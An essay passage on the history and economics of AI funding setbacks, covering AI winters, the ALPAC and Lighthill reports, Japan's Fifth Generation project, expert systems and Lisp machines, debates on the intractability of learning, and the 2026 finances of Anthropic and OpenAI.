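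The proof also makes it harder to separate grind from insight. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that he and his colleagues were "pretty sure" the problem would require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. If Alpöge and Claude's proof contains such an idea, years of spending on larger computers and more training, which looked like grind, helped produce an insight. Mathematicians are still studying the proof's 17 million lines to find out.

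## Failed investments and what they show

Anthropic disclosed an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter of 2026, as Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Eighteen days later, Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which one of the company's models had helped to produce. People who say that AI has failed often combine the complaint that investors did not get their money back by the promised date with the claim that nobody can build the technology at all.

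The best-known failures in AI's history are *AI winters*, periods in which funding for AI and interest in it fell after researchers failed to keep their promises. In 1984 Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned a meeting of American AI researchers that one was coming. They predicted that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders, until serious research stopped, and they compared this to a nuclear winter. Because an AI winter is an event in funding, any conclusion about machines drawn from one needs further argument.

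### Losing money on a sure thing

Suppose a government agency pays $10 million a year for research on a translation machine. The researchers promise to finish in ten years, and the agency expects the machine to be worth $300 million. The agency could earn 8 per cent a year elsewhere, so a dollar that arrives in ten years is worth about 46 cents today. In today's money, the ten payments cost $67 million and the machine is worth $139 million, so the agency should pay.

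Ten years later there is no machine. The researchers now know what remains to be done, and everybody agrees that they will certainly succeed in another 25 years. A dollar that arrives in 25 years is worth about 15 cents today, so the machine is worth $44 million in today's money, while the remaining payments would cost $107 million. The agency should stop paying, although nobody doubts that the machine can be built.

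A scientist on the project might be equally right to continue, since she isn't the one buying a translation machine. If she learns something new about grammar every year, the project may be a better use of her career than any other problem open to her. Somebody also has to do the 25 years of work if the machine is ever to be built. A different agency, one that funds research for the knowledge it produces, could reasonably support her.

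A lost investment is some evidence that a project was impossible, because an impossible project would lose money. But a project that merely takes too long loses money just as reliably, so the loss does little to show which kind of project it was.

### Translation: the ALPAC report

In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation. All three had been paying for machine translation for about a decade. One member was Oettinger, whose gloomy view of the field Dreyfus had quoted.

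ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, went through the committee's accounts and thought $12 million to $13 million was more accurate. The larger figure included computer equipment, linguistics that had little to do with translation, and $59,000 for the committee itself.

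The committee found that the promised machine, which would turn Russian technical writing into good English without human help, did not exist for general scientific text. After eight years of work, a project at Georgetown University still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations. In one test, readers of uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

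The committee also found that a good translation machine would be worth little. The government spent only about $13 million a year on translation of every kind, so even a free and flawless machine could not have saved more than that. There was also no shortage of translators. One government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. It charged $16 per 1,000 English words, while the Air Force's corrected machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words.

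The committee saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, but it did not call the goal impossible. It quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, though nobody could guess when. It thought researchers should continue "in the name of science", and its chairman, John Pierce, suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computer research into language. Much as in the example above, the committee was therefore advising agencies to stop if they wanted cheaper translations but to continue if they wanted to understand language.

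Few people remembered the second half. According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years and convinced the public that it was hopeless. Nelson (1967), in *Science*, found only a few American institutions with projects, including the University of Texas and the CIA.

Hutchins also thinks that people exaggerate the report's effect. Harvard's project ended in 1964 and Georgetown's government funding had stopped the year before, so ALPAC caused neither, and the Texas group carried on until 1975. He agrees that the translations were poor and had not justified the money. He mainly criticizes the committee for considering only what American agencies and scientists needed translated from Russian, and ignoring the needs of commerce and industry. A manufacturer that sells to twenty countries would have valued a working machine very differently.

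### Lighthill's technical argument

Lighthill's survey for Britain's Science Research Council also had a financial purpose, since researchers at Edinburgh wanted an expensive American computer. Lighthill did not estimate the cost of any proposals, but he noticed that scientists were still making promises. In 1972 respected scientists wrote to him that an all-purpose intelligence might arrive in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

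The council published Lighthill's survey with replies from four other scientists (*Lighthill Report*, Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill and the four disagreed mostly about whether there was a science of intelligence separate from engineering and the study of the brain. But Lighthill also made a technical argument that would have applied even if research had cost nothing.

Lighthill started from the combinatorial explosion. In chess the explosion comes from the number of possible moves, but he was more concerned with the number of ways to combine pieces of knowledge. Suppose a program stores 100 facts and must find three that together answer a question. There are 161,700 possible sets of three. With 1,000 facts there are 166 million, so ten times as much knowledge makes the search about a thousand times as long. If the answer depends on five facts out of the 1,000, there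 are more than 8 trillion sets.

Faster computers don't help much either. If a program that looks for proofs has ten possible next steps at every point, and computers double in speed every two years, the program can look one step further ahead about every six and a half years. Lighthill reported that the people most involved in proving theorems by general logical methods now said the explosion in possibilities had cancelled out the gains from better machines.

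Lighthill then argued that programs avoided the combinatorial explosion only when people put a great deal of specialised knowledge into them. One of his examples was DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of a molecule from the masses of its fragments and did well because its programmers had built in detailed knowledge of chemistry. Chess programs chose moves by scoring positions with a formula that people had written from their own experience of the game. In his view, the intelligence in such programs was human, and the computer contributed speed and reliability.

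If that is so, success in one field doesn't help in another, because the chemistry in DENDRAL is useless for chess. Winograd's SHRDLU had persuaded some researchers that a more general approach was possible. Lighthill admired it but pointed out that a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about blocks on a table. A program that discussed a much wider world in the same way would run into the combinatorial explosion again.

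Lighthill concluded that a general-purpose program was as remote as ever. He expected AI to break up over the next 25 years, with its practical work joining engineering and its models of the brain joining psychology and biology. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000, though he suggested that clever software might never reproduce the brain's ability to organise itself. He offered no proof of this, and most of his argument was a forecast for the twentieth century. It was a good forecast of when general-purpose programs would arrive.

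Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who broadly agreed with Lighthill, warned that it would be disastrous to conclude that AI should get no support. Lighthill's report nevertheless caused a loss of confidence among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. A major new British programme began only after a review meeting in September 1982.

### How programs reduced the search

McCarthy replied that AI researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that "heuristic" normally means a device for reducing it, whereas Lighthill had used the word to mean stored human experience. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, answered that working out how to express such experience in a program was itself a scientific problem. He thought nobody could yet know how much good heuristics could achieve. These replies show that Lighthill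 had not discovered a fatal flaw, but not that researchers had solved the combinatorial explosion in the twenty years they had known about it.

The size of the explosion depends heavily on the method. With alpha-beta pruning, once a program has found one strong reply to a bad move, it can skip the other replies. In the best case this cuts the 729 million lines of play in six turns of chess to about 54,000 without changing the move the program chooses.

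McCarthy also stressed the ability to divide a problem into parts that hardly affect each other. A problem with ten steps and ten choices at each step has 10 billion possible solutions. If the first five steps are independent of the last five, a program can solve the halves separately. Each half has 100,000 possibilities, so the program has 200,000 to examine, because the numbers add instead of multiplying.

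Neither device refutes Lighthill's claim that people must supply the knowledge. In 1972 he correctly wrote that nobody thought learning programs were applicable to chess. Even Samuel's checkers program had relied on features that Samuel chose. AlphaZero needed no hand-chosen features, and it learned to judge positions so well that it could examine far fewer of them than Deep Blue did.

In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues trained a neural network to play chess without looking ahead. It estimated how good each legal move was and chose the one it rated highest. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level. The network had learned from 10 million games in which Stockfish, a conventional chess program, had scored the moves by searching. The search therefore took place before play, and the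 network applied what it had learned to positions that were not in its training data.

Lighthill thought that the more general a program was, the less likely it was to succeed. Machine learning weakened this trade-off, because programmers could use much the same methods to train networks to play chess, translate text or interpret photographs. The networks still needed a great deal of knowledge, but nobody had to write it out separately for each subject.

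### A proof that learning is intractable?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) use the combinatorial explosion to argue against learning itself. They imagine an engineer who can freely collect examples of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method. She wants a program of limited size that behaves like a person, but it only has to do noticeably better than random guessing.

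Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this task is *intractable*. Roughly, if a method could always perform it in a reasonable time, it could also be used to solve a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have no fast general solution. As the situations become more complex, the task would soon take more time than is available. They conclude that systems built in the near future can be at best "decoys", which only appear to be like human minds.

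Michael Guerzhoy (2024) answered the proof in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. The proof assumes that the learning method has to cope with any pattern of situations and responses, including patterns that are extremely hard to learn. Human behaviour is one such pattern, and the proof does not show that it is among the hard ones. Guerzhoy thinks anyone repairing the proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the fact that every learning system learns some patterns more easily than others.

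His objection is convincing. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is also intractable in general, yet in 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest. The proof by van Rooij and colleagues also uses very little information about people. Much the same reasoning, applied to what translators write instead of what people do, would suggest that no network could learn to translate. A better version would have to identify something in human behaviour that makes it hard to learn, and show that existing networks have not learned it.

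### A speech programme that met its targets

In 1971 the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began a programme to build computers that understood speech. The reference publisher EBSCO gives its budget as $15 million over five years. The organisers set specific targets, which Reddy recounts in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*: a system had to understand connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, and get the meaning wrong less than 10 per cent of the time.

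In 1976 Harpy, a system from Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University, met the targets. It had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, got the meaning wrong 5 per cent of the time and needed about a tenth of the computing power allowed. Reddy called the programme one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget.

ARPA nevertheless stopped funding this kind of work and did not resume until 1984. Harpy could process only requests for documents in a fixed grammar, and each sentence cost about $5 to process. Hearsay-II, a more flexible system from the same group, got 42 per cent of sentences wrong when the grammar became more complex. The researchers had done what they promised, but the result was of little practical use to ARPA.

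One of the programme's most valuable ideas came from a system that performed poorly. In 1974 James Baker's Dragon used a Markov model, which treated speech as a sequence of hidden states connected by probabilities. On average it got 51 per cent of sentences wrong, and it ran five to ten times slower than the group's first system. Reddy noted that later systems had kept some of Dragon's ideas but dropped the Markov model. Researchers returned to Markov models in the 1980s and used them in most speech recognition until neural networks replaced them. Baker co-founded a company that sold dictation software.

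According to the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, ten of the agency's language programmes over forty years produced technology that later reached popular consumer products. Anyone judging the investment in 1976 would have had good reason to dismiss Dragon.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 with the country's main electronics companies. It spent about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million) over ten years. The plan was to build computers that could reason, converse and translate by performing enormous numbers of logical inferences at the same time.

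Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck promoted the idea to Americans in their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*. They warned that the United States would lose its lead in computing unless it responded with a programme on the scale of the moon landings. Weizenbaum reviewed the book that October in The New York Review of Books. He expected the Japanese to build remarkable hardware, but nothing radically ahead of American designs. He thought full success was very unlikely if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings.

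Both forecasts were accurate. By 1992 the project had built working computers with hundreds of processors, but they did not converse or reason as its planners had described. Few companies wanted them, because ordinary computers had become fast and cheap. The ministry offered the software free to anyone and closed the project after a short extension.

Most of Weizenbaum's review would have applied even if the project had succeeded. The book described a robot that would keep old people company and never tire of their stories, and a newspaper that would learn what amused or angered its reader. He was appalled by a world in which people hardly needed to meet. He also thought that the case for an American project was mainly military, and urged students to find out how their work would be used before they chose it.

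Feigenbaum and McCorduck replied in December, in an exchange of letters with Weizenbaum. They said the robot companion was an obvious joke, and that they had suspended work on it to build Weizenbaum an expert system for recognising jokes. They also suggested replacing the computer with "reading and writing" in the passages he had quoted, since much of the world's wickedness depends on writing. This is a fair reply to anyone who condemns a technology because people can misuse it, but Weizenbaum had objected to particular uses. They did not defend the prediction that the Japanese would succeed, or give a source for their claim, which Weizenbaum had challenged, that von Neumann had written a long argument against machine intelligence.

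Weizenbaum answered that even a machine invented as a joke could and would be built. He was right, as companies now sell talking companions for old people, and news services select stories by tracking what their readers look at. The Fifth Generation project lost its money without producing either, and others later built both by different means.

### Expert systems and Lisp machines

American companies had their own boom. At Digital Equipment Corporation, an expert system called XCON checked customers' orders for computers and worked out which parts each order needed. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* reports that by 1986 XCON was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year, and that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The industry's salesmen promised that companies could store their best employees'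 knowledge in programs.

Many of these programs ran on Lisp machines, expensive computers designed for Lisp, the programming language that McCarthy had created for AI research. The market for them collapsed in 1987, and one manufacturer, Lisp Machines Inc., failed that year. Symbolics, the largest manufacturer, had sold more than $100 million worth of equipment in a year at its peak, but went bankrupt in 1993.

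Customers had found that cheaper general-purpose workstations could run Lisp well enough. A company that replaced its Symbolics computer with an ordinary workstation could keep using much the same expert system. Investors in Symbolics lost heavily because the computing needed for AI had become cheaper, which if anything improved the prospects of AI research.

The troubles of the expert systems are more informative. XCON grew to thousands of rules, and staff had to keep rewriting them as the company's products changed. Systems with less obvious uses often cost more to maintain than they saved. These maintenance costs support Dreyfus's criticism of hand-written rules, because they resulted from the method. But they are not evidence against programs that learn. Rule-based programs also survived in banks and factories, where people often stopped calling them AI.

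### Doubts about the first winter

The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the usual story that the ALPAC and Lighthill reports brought on a first AI winter in the 1970s. In *There Was No "First AI Winter"* (2023), he argues that AI grew as a field during that decade, with more researchers and more universities teaching it, and that the cuts mainly hurt a few laboratories that had depended on generous military grants. The collapse of expert systems is usually said to have brought on a second winter, and Haigh accepts that the later boom ended in a real bust, which he described in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (2024).

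Haigh's case is stronger for the United States than for Britain, where the loss of confidence was severe. If he is right, sceptics can't treat the 1970s as a decade in which the experts themselves gave up, and optimists can't attribute all of its slow progress to a general shortage of money. Moravec's point that researchers were buying much cheaper computers would still stand.

In 2018, Chauvet described an even more regular pattern, a cycle of about thirty years in which early successes led to philosophical criticism and then to unexpected difficulties or stagnation. He dated the rounds of criticism to 1958, 1988 and 2018. The regularity depends partly on dating the first round to 1958, though it consists mainly of Dreyfus's paper, which appeared in 1965. AI did face criticism in 2018, but progress became much faster in the years that followed.

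### Losses and progress in 2026

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from about 144 per cent to about 47 per cent. The company also went from an operating profit to an operating loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Most of its $23.3 billion net loss was an accounting charge on notes that can be converted into shares.

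Growth has slowed, but if revenue kept rising by 47 per cent a quarter, it would be nearly five times as high after a year. The larger risk is the $895 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend, mostly on computing, which equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Even if its models work exactly as advertised, the company could therefore fail because customers pay less for them than it expected or buy similar ones from somebody else.

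OpenAI's position looks weaker. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026) put its revenue at the end of November at a rate of about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026) reported an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. During the two months of flat revenue, the company released proofs of some of the best-known conjectures in computer science and optimisation. Anyone who judged its models by its sales would have concluded that they had stopped improving.

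Investors may eventually decide that they have paid too much. A fall in investment would show that they expected lower profits, which could happen for many reasons, such as higher interest rates, cheaper competitors or a shortage of electricity. Something similar happened to the companies that laid fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Global Crossing went bankrupt in 2002, but its cables worked, and other companies used them to carry internet traffic.

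A fall in investment could itself slow AI down. Suppose the computing used to train the largest models has been growing fourfold a year, about threefold because companies spend more and the rest because computing gets cheaper. If spending stopped growing, a tenfold increase in computing would take about eight years instead of about twenty months. Better methods might make up some of the difference, but progress would probably slow. People would then be tempted to say that AI had reached its limit and that investors had been right to leave, even though their leaving had caused the slowdown.

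If a company trained a model with ten times as much computing power and found it no better than the last one, that would be good evidence that its methods were reaching their limits. But if the company could not afford to train the larger model, nobody would know how good it would have been.
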